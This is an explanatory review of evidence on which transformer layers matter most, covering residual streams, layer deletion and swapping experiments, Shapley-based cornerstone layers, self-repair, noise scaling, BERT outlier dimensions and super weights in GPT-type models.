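# Which layers of a transformer matter most: evidence on the sensitivity of early and late layers

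## How layers are stacked and what it means for one to matter

A transformer language model processes text through a stack of similar layers. Each layer adjusts a numerical representation of the text and passes it to the next. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers and GPT-3 has 96. Many studies report that damaging the layers nearest the input hurts a model far more than damaging later ones. This holds for most GPT-type models when they are scored on multiple-choice questions. It does not hold for the last layer, for BERT models that are not retrained after the damage, or for tasks that require a long written answer.

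### The layer and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Before the first layer, a lookup table turns each token into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. After the last layer, another table of weights turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

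Each layer, or block, has two parts, attention and a feed-forward part. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes both in detail. Attention moves information between positions in the text. In a GPT-type model, it computes, for each token, a weight for that token and every earlier one, uses these weights to mix information from their vectors, and adds the mixture to the token's own vector. In the text "The Eiffel Tower is in", only attention can carry information about "Eiffel" to the position of "in", where the model must predict the next word. The feed-forward part processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the original vector.

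Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Both add to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. If x(l) is the stream as it enters layer l, and f is everything the layer computes from it, then

x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l))

with different learned weights inside f for each layer. Applying this repeatedly, from the embedding x(0) up through L layers, gives

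x(L) = x(0) + f(x(0)) + f(x(1)) + … + f(x(L−1))

so the final vector is the embedding plus one contribution from each layer. The notation hides some detail. In most models the feed-forward part works on the stream after attention has already added to it, whereas in the Pythia models, a family built for research, the two parts run side by side.

### Why a model can survive the loss of a layer

Deleting a layer removes its term f(x(l)) from the sum, but the rest of the stream still reaches the next layer. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, compared image classifiers with and without this addition. In a 15-layer network of the older VGG design, where each layer's output replaces its input, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. In a 110-layer residual network, deleting a single block made no noticeable difference,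 apart from a modest loss at the few blocks that shrink the image. They explain this by counting the routes from input to output. Data can pass through each residual block or around it, so three blocks offer eight routes and deleting one block still leaves four, whereas VGG has only one route to begin with.

The terms of the sum are not independent, however, because each layer computes its contribution from everything added before it. Take a model with three layers A, B and C and an input x. Its output is

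x + A(x) + B(x + A(x)) + C(x + A(x) + B(x + A(x)))

If layer C is removed, the output is x + A(x) + B(x + A(x)), and A and B compute exactly what they did before. If layer A is removed instead, the output is x + B(x) + C(x + B(x)). This loses A's own term and also gives B and C inputs of a kind they did not receive in training.

*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) uses a cascade argument to predict that deleting an early layer should do much more harm than deleting a late one, because the change passes through more layers on its way to the output. The paper also argues that deleting a layer does little harm if that layer alters the residual stream only slightly, since the next layer then receives nearly the same input as before.

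The argument establishes a tendency and no more. Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, write out what happens to a small change on its way up. To a first approximation, deleting layer l changes the final vector by

−(I + J(L−1)) × … × (I + J(l+1)) × f(x(l))

where I is the identity matrix, which passes the change along unaltered, and each J describes how one later layer responds to a small change in its input. Those responses can enlarge the change, but they can also shrink it, turn it in another direction or cancel it. More layers above a deletion therefore mean more chances of repair as well as more chances of harm.

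The measured damage from deleting a layer also does not fall gradually from the first layer to the last, as it should if it depended only on how many layers follow. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) tested single deletions and found that only the first layer was crucial, while deleting any other made almost no difference. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) examined a 30-layer model in which deleting layer 11 did the most harm and deleting layer 3 did little, although a change at layer 3 passes through eight more layers. A layer's contribution evidently matters at least as much as its position.

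### Normalisation, and two families of model

Layers also contain layer normalisation, a step that shifts and scales a vector so that its entries have mean zero and standard deviation one, then applies a learned scale and offset. Designers put it in one of two places. With F standing for either part of a layer, attention or feed-forward, and LN for the normalisation, Li, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Mix-LN*, write them as

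Pre-LN: x + F(LN(x))

Post-LN: LN(x + F(x))

The residual sum given earlier is exact for Pre-LN, where the normalisation sits inside f. Under Post-LN, each normalisation rescales the whole running total, so the sum is only approximate. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) states that the original Transformer and BERT use Post-LN. GPT, Llama and Mistral models use Pre-LN, and Li and colleagues blame it for the weakness of these models' late layers.

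BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced at Google in *BERT* (2018), also differs from GPT in its training task. It learns to fill in hidden words, and every layer can use the text on both sides of a position. Users then normally fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower task, with one extra output layer. A GPT-type model learns to predict the next token from the ones before it, and people often use it without further training for the task. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) calls the two types masked and autoregressive; other papers call them bidirectional and unidirectional.

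The two families thus tend to differ in training task, normalisation and typical use together. Li and colleagues found that early layers were more dispensable in BERT-large and late layers in Llama 2 7B, but they acknowledge that this comparison alone cannot show that normalisation caused the difference.

### Early, late and the numbering of layers

Early layers are those near the input, and late layers are those near the output. Many papers call early layers "bottom" or "shallow" and late layers "top" or "deep", but usage varies. Li and colleagues, for example, use "top" for the layers of Llama 2 7B nearest the input.

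Papers also differ in whether they number layers from 0 or 1. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) numbers the layers of GPT-J from 1 to 28, while *Anatomical Heterogeneity* calls the first layer layer 0. Some papers use both conventions. Gromov and colleagues sum over layers 0 to L−1, but their simplest pruning rule, which removes layers up to and including L−1 and keeps the last, makes sense only if the count starts at 1. Being off by one layer is harmless in the middle of the stack but serious at the input, where the first layer can be indispensable while the second or third can be removed with almost no effect.

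Papers can also differ in what they count as a layer. In *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) count the attention and feed-forward parts of a block as separate layers, so deleting one "layer" in their experiments removes only part of a block.

### Four meanings of importance

Most commonly, a layer is said to matter if removing it makes the model perform worse. To test this, an experimenter skips one layer of a trained model, lets the residual stream carry the vector past the gap, and measures how much performance drops. Researchers call this ablation; layer pruning removes layers permanently to make a model smaller. Abbes and colleagues define a layer's "necessity" as the model's loss (its prediction error) without the layer minus its loss with the layer in place. A critical layer is one for which this difference is large. Measuring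 necessity requires a separate test for every layer, so some papers instead measure how much each layer changes the direction of the vector. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) found that this measure poorly predicts the actual damage from removing a layer.

An experimenter can also leave the layer in and disturb it by adding noise to its weights, resetting them to earlier values or swapping the layer with its neighbour. These changes can affect the model differently from removal. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* that swapping two adjacent layers in the middle of GPT-2 and Pythia models did less harm than deleting a layer, which suggests that the exact order of the operations there matters less than their presence. Ferrando and colleagues point out that both removal and noise can push the rest of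 the model into states that never arise in ordinary use. Some of the measured damage may therefore come from giving later layers unusual input rather than from losing what the layer supplied.

A little retraining can often undo such damage, so some researchers count only the damage that remains afterward. Gromov and colleagues removed layers from their models and then gave them a small amount of further training, which they call healing and others call recovery training. This brought next-token prediction back to near its original level, even after large cuts. Damage that persists after retraining is better evidence that the missing layers held something the others could not easily replace, though the result still depends on how long the retraining lasts and what text it uses. *Anatomical Heterogeneity* applies a narrower version of this test. It adds noise to one layer's weights, freezes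 all the other layers, and counts the training steps the damaged layer needs to recover.

A layer can also matter because someone can read a piece of information out of the model, or change it, at that depth. Researchers usually read information with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the residual stream at one depth. A successful probe shows that the information is present there, but not that later layers use it, and it gives little evidence about where to make a change. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts to particular depths in GPT-J and found that the traced location gave almost no help in predicting which layer would be best to edit.

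The layers that matter most to a trained model can differ from those that matter most in fine-tuning. Abbes and colleagues ranked each model's layers by necessity, meaning how much deleting a layer harms the model, and by plasticity, meaning how much its weights changed during fine-tuning. In every transformer they tested with up to 14 billion parameters, the two rankings were negatively correlated: the model depended most on its early layers, while fine-tuning mostly changed the late ones. The correlation was weaker but still negative when they left out the first layer. In two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, it was close to zero because fine-tuning also changed the early layers considerably.

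### Measures of damage

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model assigned to each actual next token, so a perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. It has no upper limit, and removing a critical layer can multiply it several hundredfold.

KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, here usually the next-token predictions of the damaged and intact models. It is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p and q are the probabilities from the two models, and it is zero only when they agree exactly. Because it measures change rather than error, it registers a shift even when the intact model was wrong.

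*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to grade question-and-answer tests. In likelihood scoring, without having the model write anything, the evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each offered answer, given the question, and counts the most probable one as its choice. With four options, a ruined model still gets about 25% right by chance, so that is the effective minimum score. In generative scoring, the model writes its own answer, token by token, and the evaluator checks the text, for instance by comparing it with a reference answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) associates likelihood scoring with models fresh from pretraining and the matching of written answers with models trained further to follow instructions.

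The scoring method can change which layers look important. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from two 8-billion-parameter models and tested them on the same questions with likelihood scoring and with written answers. Under likelihood scoring, most of the damage came from removing the earliest layers. When the models had to write their answers, removing middle and late layers also caused substantial losses. A plausible reason is that likelihood scoring only requires the right option to stay ahead of the wrong ones, whereas in a written answer each token becomes input for the next, so a small early error can ruin the rest of the answer.

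## Deleting or swapping single layers in a trained model

Skipping one layer at a time gives the most direct evidence of which layers a trained model depends on. Lad and colleagues did this with 16 models, ranging from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Microsoft's Phi, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Their most detailed results are for GPT-2 and Pythia. They also swapped neighbouring layers, for example running layer 4 before layer 3, and left the rest in order. They tested the models on a million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of documents.

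Models with a single layer deleted or swapped kept 72 to 95% of their original top predictions, the tokens they had assigned the highest probability, without any retraining. That range apparently excludes changes to the first layer. Deleting the first layer, or swapping it with the second, ruined every model, regardless of size or family. The ruined models spread their probability thinly over many tokens instead of repeating one fixed token.

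Swapping the last layer with the one before it did similar damage in some models, but GPT-2 models kept most of their predictions. On three standard tests, HellaSwag (common sense), ARC-Easy (school science) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), deleting or swapping layers generally caused large losses at either end of the stack but not in the middle.

### The first layer as part of the embedding

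Lad and colleagues argue that the first layer is an extension of the embedding, converting each token's embedding into the form that all later layers use. Deleting the first layer leaves the later layers with raw embeddings, which they never received in training.

Swapping the first two layers makes the model fail, even though no layer has been removed. The second layer now receives the raw embeddings, and the first layer receives the second layer's output. In the middle of the stack, however, a swap usually does less harm than a deletion.

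The paper goes too far in describing the first layer as a function of the current token only. This is true of the feed-forward part of Pythia's first layer, which runs in parallel with attention and works directly on the embedding. But attention in the first layer already mixes in information from earlier tokens, and in GPT-2 and Llama the feed-forward part works on the result. Deleting the first layer therefore removes some context in these models as well as the conversion.

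### Four proposed stages

Based on the deletion results and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose that a model processes text in four stages. In the first, which they call detokenization, the early layers join tokens into words and names. These layers attend mostly to the few tokens just before the current one. In Pythia 2.8B, they found an attention head (one of several attention units that run in parallel within a layer) that carries information from the earlier pieces of a long word, such as "refurbishments", to its last piece.

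The next stage is feature engineering, in which the model computes the meanings of words in context. A probe that classifies whether a word such as "bank" has the same sense in two sentences is most accurate around the middle layers. The model is still far from a prediction at that depth. The logit lens, which applies the model's output table to the residual stream partway up and skips the remaining layers, gives widely spread probabilities until about halfway.

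The probabilities then narrow in a stage called prediction ensembling. The feed-forward parts contain more and more "prediction neurons", which strongly raise the scores of particular tokens and are most common at about 85% of the depth. In GPT-2 XL, groups of these neurons predicted whether the next token would end in "-ing" better than single neurons did. In the last stage, residual sharpening, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them, and the model drops unlikely candidates. Running a block of five layers from the second half of the stack twice made the predictions more certain, which fits this account.

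Deletion experiments give stronger evidence for the first and last stages than for the two middle ones, feature engineering and prediction ensembling. Removing a layer from either middle stage does little harm, so the evidence for the boundary between them comes from probes, the logit lens and neuron counts. These methods don't show what the model needs at that depth. The paper describes the stage boundaries as approximate and adds that one layer may take part in several stages and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

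### Cornerstone layers and the Shapley value

Deleting one layer at a time can miss the importance of layers that compensate for each other. Suppose a model scores 70%, and deleting either layer A or layer B alone leaves the score unchanged, but deleting both lowers it to 25%. Single deletions would suggest that neither layer matters.

The Shapley value deals with such cases. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. For member i of a group N with n members, it is

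φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S of N that leaves out i, |S| is the number of members in S, and v(S) is what S achieves on its own. The second bracket is the gain when i joins S. The first is a weight that makes every order of joining count equally. In the example, A adds 45 points if it joins first and nothing if B is already there, so its value is 22.5, and so is B's.

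Zhang and colleagues treated a model's attention and feed-forward parts as members of a group and divided credit for the model's test accuracy among them. Llama 3 8B has 64 such parts, so an exact calculation would mean testing 2^64 versions of it. They instead removed at most four parts at a time, because a model that has lost many parts scores at chance no matter which others are removed. They also removed only adjacent parts, on the assumption that distant parts affect each other less. For 64 parts, their formula gives 248 combinations.

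Both shortcuts bias the result. Leaving out badly damaged models drops many comparisons in which restoring a part would gain almost nothing, so the values come out too high. The paper maintains that the ranking stays accurate, but each part's share of the total could still shift. The method also misses cases where parts far apart in the network back each other up. Because so few parts are removed at once, the estimates are closer to an average over small deletions than to true Shapley values.

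Even so, the top three parts hold far more than an equal share of the total, which would be about 5% in Llama 3 8B and 2% in Llama 3 70B. The table gives their actual share, the parts labeled cornerstone layers in the paper (numbered from 0), and the average loss of accuracy from deleting a single part.

| Model | Share of top three parts | Cornerstone layers | Loss from deleting a cornerstone | Loss from deleting another part |
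|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29.1% | attention 0, feed-forward 0, feed-forward 1 | 29.3% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.0% | attention 0, feed-forward 0, feed-forward 3 | 36.7% | 0.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37.5% | attention 0, experts 0, experts 1 | 23.5% | 1.3% |

The scores are averages over six tests made up of yes/no or multiple-choice questions. Removing one cornerstone layer usually lowered the Llama models' accuracy to chance. Mixtral stayed above chance on five of the six tests after losing a cornerstone layer. Each of its layers has eight feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one, and uses only some of them for any one token. Zhang and colleagues suggest that switching between experts keeps the model from relying too heavily on any one part, but they did not test this.

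Attention 0 and feed-forward 0 make up the first layer, so the result agrees with the collapse Lad and colleagues observed. The other cornerstones are harder to explain as an extended embedding. In Llama 3 70B, the feed-forward part of the fourth layer matters more than those of the second and third, which are closer to the input.

### The last layer

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, removed single layers from Llama 2 7B and from Baichuan2 7B, a model developed mainly for Chinese. Performance often fell most when they removed one of the first few layers or the last layer, and it fell only slightly for most layers from the middle onward.

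Removing the last layer hurt the model more than the researchers' own theory predicted. In a Pre-LN model, normalisation fixes the size of each layer's input, so each layer's contribution stays about the same size while the residual vector grows. In a newly initialised model, the vector's length grows roughly with the square root of the number of layers passed. Each layer should therefore turn the vector a little less than the one before, and the last layer should be among the easiest to remove.

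Men and colleagues removed the last layer of Llama 2 7B, first whole and then in parts, and measured perplexity on 100 samples from PG19, a collection of old books. The intact model scored 7.60. Removing the whole layer raised perplexity to 13.37, removing only the attention part raised it to 7.65, and removing only the feed-forward part raised it to 12.35, so nearly all the damage comes from losing the feed-forward part. They conclude that this part belongs with the output table and helps turn the final vector into scores for tokens.

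On this reading, layers at both ends of the stack translate between tokens and the representation that the middle layers use, but the early end is more fragile. A perplexity of 13.37 is less than twice the original, and a model at that level still predicts text passably, whereas every model that Lad and colleagues tested failed without its first layer.

### Skipping, reordering and running the middle layers in parallel

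Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, found the same pattern when they skipped or switched single layers in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B. They then altered all the middle layers at once, leaving the same number of layers untouched at each end. They skipped the middle layers, ran them in reverse or random order, ran them in parallel on the same input and averaged the results, or replaced each one with a copy of the central layer. They graded each version on five tests, using a scale where 0 is the score from guessing and 1 is the intact model's score.

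Copying the central layer was by far the worst change and quickly reduced the model to guessing. The other changes degraded performance gradually as they affected more layers. Of these, skipping layers did the most harm, followed by running them in parallel, reversing them, and putting them in random order, so keeping a middle layer in the wrong place is better than removing it.

Sun and colleagues conclude from this that the middle layers share one form of representation, since each can work on the output of almost any other, but perform different functions, since copies of one cannot replace the rest. The evidence for different functions is weaker, because they also found that repeating one layer drove the residual stream away from its usual range. Some of the damage therefore comes from the repetition itself rather than from losing the other layers' functions.

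One variant did better than all of these. The authors ran the middle layers in parallel, fed the average back into the same layers, and did this three times. The best number of rounds rose roughly in proportion to the number of layers involved. They had expected looping to help if some layers contribute only after others have prepared the input. Simple arithmetic offers another explanation. If M layers run in parallel on the input x, the average of their outputs is

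x + [f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_M(x)] / M

so every contribution shrinks to 1/M of its normal size. More layers then require more rounds to build up the usual total, even if the layers do not depend on each other at all.

Arithmetic problems suffered most from these changes. For example, Llama 2 7B with parallel layers set up a shopping problem correctly but calculated three times $16.50 as $50.50. Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama, while Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order. BERT-Large also declined gradually, but the standard BERT test includes fine-tuning, which gave the altered model a chance to adapt. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a second set of BERT tests in which they trained only an added output layer, and it is these results that are comparable with Llama's.

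### A 30-layer map with "anti-layers"

The failure of the copied layers shows that a wrong layer can be worse than none. This matters for interpreting *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, Tomasz Wietrzykowski's map of SmolLM2-135M, a small model with 30 layers numbered from 0. Although the paper speaks of ablation, its main test overwrites a layer's weights with the average of those in the two adjacent layers, rather than skipping the layer. Perplexity rose by about 63,000% at layer 11, 9,900% at layer 10 and 2,700% at layer 1, but by less than 30% at most others.

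The average of a layer's two neighbours is a neutral substitute for it only if adjacent layers have similar weights, and the paper's figures suggest that they do not. Wietrzykowski found that the change in weights from one layer to the next has a correlation of about −0.5 with the change at the following step, and took this as a sign that each layer partly undoes the last. But unrelated weights would give the same correlation. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be independent weights with the same variance s. The differences w₂ − w₁ and w₃ − w₂ share only w₂, with opposite signs, so their covariance is −s. Each has variance 2s, so the correlation is exactly −0.5. The replacement layer is therefore unlike the layers the model was trained with, and the enormous losses reflect both the absence of the old layer and the harm the new one does.

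The test also fails at the ends of the stack, where a layer has only one neighbour. The paper reports a change of 0.0% for the first and last layers and labels both redundant, probably because nothing was replaced. Adding noise to their weights, however, raised perplexity from 22.6 to 38.6 for the first layer and to 1,289 for the last. Zeroing all nine layers labelled redundant on the map, including these two, raised perplexity above 15 million.

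The most surprising claim is that layers 14 and 17 are "anti-layers", which make the model worse. Replacing layer 17 improved perplexity by only 0.6%, and replacing layer 14 worsened it by 5.0%. The noise tests gave stronger support. Adding noise to layer 14 lowered perplexity to 19.4, and adding it to layer 17 lowered perplexity to 18.5. But noise in layer 5 also lowered perplexity slightly, and the paper does not call that layer an anti-layer. All these figures come from ten English sentences, so chance results on a few tokens could account for the improvement. The paper lists the small test set and the use of a single model among its limitations. Harmful layers may exist, but showing this would require testing on far more text and actually deleting the layers.

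The result for layer 11 is better supported, because adding noise to it also raised perplexity to 4,323, the highest among the 13 layers tested. So at least one small model seems to have a critical layer well away from its first and last layers.

### How later layers hide a loss

Deleting a layer can exaggerate its importance, because later layers then receive unfamiliar input. The collapse after deleting the first layer shows that the other layers depend on its output, but not how much knowledge it holds. Deletion can also understate a layer's importance, because later layers may compensate for what is missing, an effect researchers call self-repair.

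McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, replaced the outputs of single layers in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer Google DeepMind model, on 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the score of the predicted token, with its total effect, which is how far that score changes when the output is replaced and all later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. If later layers merely relied on the original output, the total effect should have been at least as large.

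Two reactions explained the difference. In one example, knocking out attention in layer 18 increased the contribution of attention in layer 20. Late feed-forward parts, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. Around the middle of the stack, the two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training, so it could not have learned these reactions that way.

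The Shapley estimates could also miss this kind of compensation, because Zhang and colleagues removed at most four neighbouring parts at a time. In a model that alternates attention and feed-forward parts, attention in layers 18 and 20 spans five.

Knocking out an early layer of Chinchilla had a large total effect but almost no direct effect, so early layers matter mainly because later layers use their output. The last layers' effect on the score is almost entirely direct, and few or no layers come after them to compensate when one is removed. That may be another reason why deleting the last layer of Llama 2 7B does more damage than deleting those before it.

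*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied the removal of single attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. It also found self-repair, but the repair was incomplete and erratic. It did almost nothing on some tokens and overcompensated on others. Part of the repair was a side effect of normalisation. Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that is left. By a rough estimate, this made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect.

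Skipping a whole layer sets its output to zero, which distorts the length of the residual stream more than other ways of removing an output. Rushing and Nanda recommend either holding the normalisation fixed or substituting the output that the same part produces on other text, as McGrath and colleagues did. Lad and colleagues used zeros to keep their deletions comparable with their swaps.

The next layer makes up for some of the loss when a layer is removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the contributions of adjacent layers in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous one had added, mostly in the first two thirds of the stack. When they subtracted a layer's contribution before it reached the next layer, the next layer often added something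 in the same direction as the missing contribution. They caution that such a large change puts the model in an unnatural state, and that other mechanisms may be at work. GPT-2 and Phi don't show this cancelling, yet GPT-2 still works well after losing middle layers, so cancelling cannot be the general reason models survive deletions.

"Repair" may also not be the right word. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds 1 to a token's score while a later one, responding to it, subtracts 0.7. Removing the first component also removes the opposition, so the score falls by only 0.3. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair in general works like this. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then weakened and eventually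 reversed these neurons' signal in steps, rather than removing the neurons. Most of the 81 later components they tested changed in nearly a straight line from the start, and 52 of them opposed the signal even in the intact model. A backup that switches on only after a loss would have stayed level and then jumped.

This is good evidence against emergency backups in that task, but the task requires only one word of output, and the components are much smaller than layers. The two studies also disagree about normalisation, which explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked. On either account, a small drop in performance after deleting a layer does not prove that the layer was doing little.

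Compensation by later layers may also widen the apparent gap between early and middle layers. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) tracked performance layer by layer in transformers that make predictions from tabular data. Performance often dropped immediately after a skipped layer, then recovered in later layers. In one model, TabPFN 2.5, it typically did not recover when the skipped layer was an early one. If language models behave the same way, a deletion test measures most of the damage from losing an early layer, but for a middle layer it measures only the damage that later layers don't repair.

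## Disturbing a layer without removing it

Experimenters can also keep every layer and alter a layer's weights or the signal passing through it. The change can range from a single number to a whole layer, so these experiments test sensitivity more directly than deletion does. To compare depths fairly, however, experimenters have to disturb early and late layers by the same amount, which is difficult.

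### Resetting a layer to its starting values

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, saved a network's random starting weights, trained the network, and then reset one layer to its starting weights while leaving the others trained. In a second test, they gave the layer new random weights from the same distribution. They did not retrain the network after either change. They call a layer "critical" if resetting it ruins performance and "ambient" if resetting it makes almost no difference.

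The experiments covered only image classifiers, not transformers. In a small network of fully connected layers trained to recognise handwritten digits, giving any layer new random weights reduced accuracy to chance. Resetting a layer to its starting weights seriously reduced accuracy only when it was the first layer. Neither set of weights contains anything learned from data, so the difference probably arises because the rest of the network adapted to the starting weights during training. The paper suggests that when a network has more capacity than it needs, the first layer does most of the learning and the later ones act as random transformations. Resets did less damage in wider networks and more in networks trained on a harder image task.

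A layer's tolerance for disturbance had no obvious relation to how much training had changed its weights, so small weight changes don't seem to explain why the later layers held up.

VGG networks also had their critical layers near the input. In residual networks, the critical layers were spread through the stack. These networks work in stages, each on a smaller version of the image, and the sensitive layers were near the start of each stage, as in a small VGG network. Most other blocks tolerated both kinds of reset. In a 152-layer network, resetting one of these blocks raised the error rate on small images from 8.54% to 8.74% on average. Transformers have residual connections but no such stages, so neither pattern applies directly to them.

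Zhang, Bengio and Singer found that networks often failed when several layers were reset to their starting weights together, even if they tolerated each reset alone. Single resets, like single deletions, can therefore make a network look more redundant than it is. Resetting every other layer worked better, and in some networks about half the layers could be reset at once.

### Equal noise is not an equal disturbance

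In a Pre-LN transformer, the residual stream usually grows as layers add to it, so the same amount of noise disturbs it less at a late layer than at an early one. Suppose an experimenter adds noise of length 1 to a vector of length 2 at an early layer and to a vector of length 20 at a late layer. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random noise is almost always nearly at right angles to the vector, so it turns the short vector by about 27 degrees and the long one by about 3. The next layer normalises its input, which removes the difference in length but not the difference in angle. The early layer would therefore look more sensitive even if both layers responded in the same way to a turn of a given size.

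Changing weights has the same problem. If altering a weight matrix shifts a layer's contribution by 0.1, the shift is 5% of a residual stream of length 2 but only 0.5% of one of length 20.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, correct for this. They add noise to the residual stream instead of the weights, and scale it to the stream's size at each layer:

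h′ = h + ε × s(h) × z

Here h is the stream, s(h) is its standard deviation at that layer, z is a vector of random numbers with variance one, and ε sets the strength of the disturbance. They measured the score of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question minus the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer. They tested Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 4B, and divided each model at the depth where the correct answer first scores highest.

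Before that point, noise with a variance of 0.02 was enough to reduce the margin considerably. After it, the margin stayed stable under much stronger noise, for example a variance of 0.1 in Qwen3 4B. These variances correspond to noise of about 14% and 32% of the stream's normal spread. So the later layers tolerate more noise even when the noise grows with the stream, and the size of the stream cannot be the whole explanation.

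The result is weaker evidence about the very first layers. In Qwen3 4B the dividing point is layer 30 of 36, so the fragile part includes most of the model and the tolerant part only the last sixth. Noise in the earlier part also passes through more layers before reaching the output. If the researchers disturbed all the layers of a part at once, the earlier part of Qwen3 4B received noise in about five times as many places as the later part. The noise variances also seem to differ between models, so the figures do not show which model is more robust.

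### Outlier dimensions in BERT

A much smaller change can do great damage if made in the right place. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) examined the scale and offset that layer normalisation applies to each entry of the vector. They found that two of the 768 entries in BERT-base, numbers 308 and 381, had scales and offsets that were both unusually large or small in at least half the layers, and called these entries outlier dimensions.

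Setting the scale and offset of both entries to zero in all 12 layers changes 48 numbers, less than 0.0001% of the model's weights. This raised BERT's loss at filling in hidden words from 2.30 to 4.53, or its perplexity from about 10 to about 93. Disabling two random entries instead left the loss at 2.31. In RoBERTa, a BERT model with a revised training procedure, changing 48 numbers raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85, and the model began to fill gaps with nonsense.

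The researchers conclude that the damage depends on both the outliers' large values and their recurrence at the same position from layer to layer. When they instead chose the same number of parameters by the size of their offsets alone, regardless of position, BERT's loss rose only to 3.42.

Disabling the outliers gives little evidence about which layers matter most. Disabling them in only the first or only the last layer had almost no effect. Disabling them in the last two layers raised the loss to 2.67, and the loss kept growing as the researchers included earlier layers. But when they disabled outliers in several layers, they always started with the last layer and added earlier ones, so the number of layers and their depth changed together. They did not test, for instance, the first six layers alone.

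The normalisation formula suggests why changing a single layer makes so little difference. BERT is a Post-LN model, so each layer ends by multiplying each entry by its scale and adding its offset. If one layer sets entry 308 to zero, the next layer adds its own offset and partly restores the missing value. Keeping the entry at zero requires changing many layers.

Fine-tuning can repair most of this damage. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both outliers in BERT after fine-tuning, it lost up to 44.1 points on a set of language tests, but when they disabled them before fine-tuning, it lost at most 2.9 points on any test. In GPT-2 large, disabling one dimension raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six raised perplexity more than 300-fold.

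### Super weights

In some GPT-type models, setting a single weight to zero badly damages performance. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, did this to Llama 7B. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Removing 7,000 other very large weights, some of them larger than this one, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

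Such "super weights" sit in the second matrix of a layer's feed-forward part. Counting layers from 0, the one in Llama 7B is in layer 2, and those in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B are in layer 1. Yu and colleagues list super weights for nine models, and all but three are in layers 1 to 4. The other three are in layer 10 of Llama 30B and in layers 7 and 24 of OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers. The paper's statement that super weights are always in an early layer is therefore too strong. But the researchers removed each weight they found before searching for the next, so the list does not show that the weight in layer 24 would be critical by itself.

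The weight multiplies an unusually large input, producing an enormous value in one entry of the residual stream at a fixed position in the text. The stream carries this value through the rest of the model. Removing the weight shrinks the value by 75%, and the model then assigns more probability to common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, whereas the damaged model's top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the enormous value by hand while leaving the weight at zero recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also matter in some other way, perhaps through its smaller effects on other tokens.

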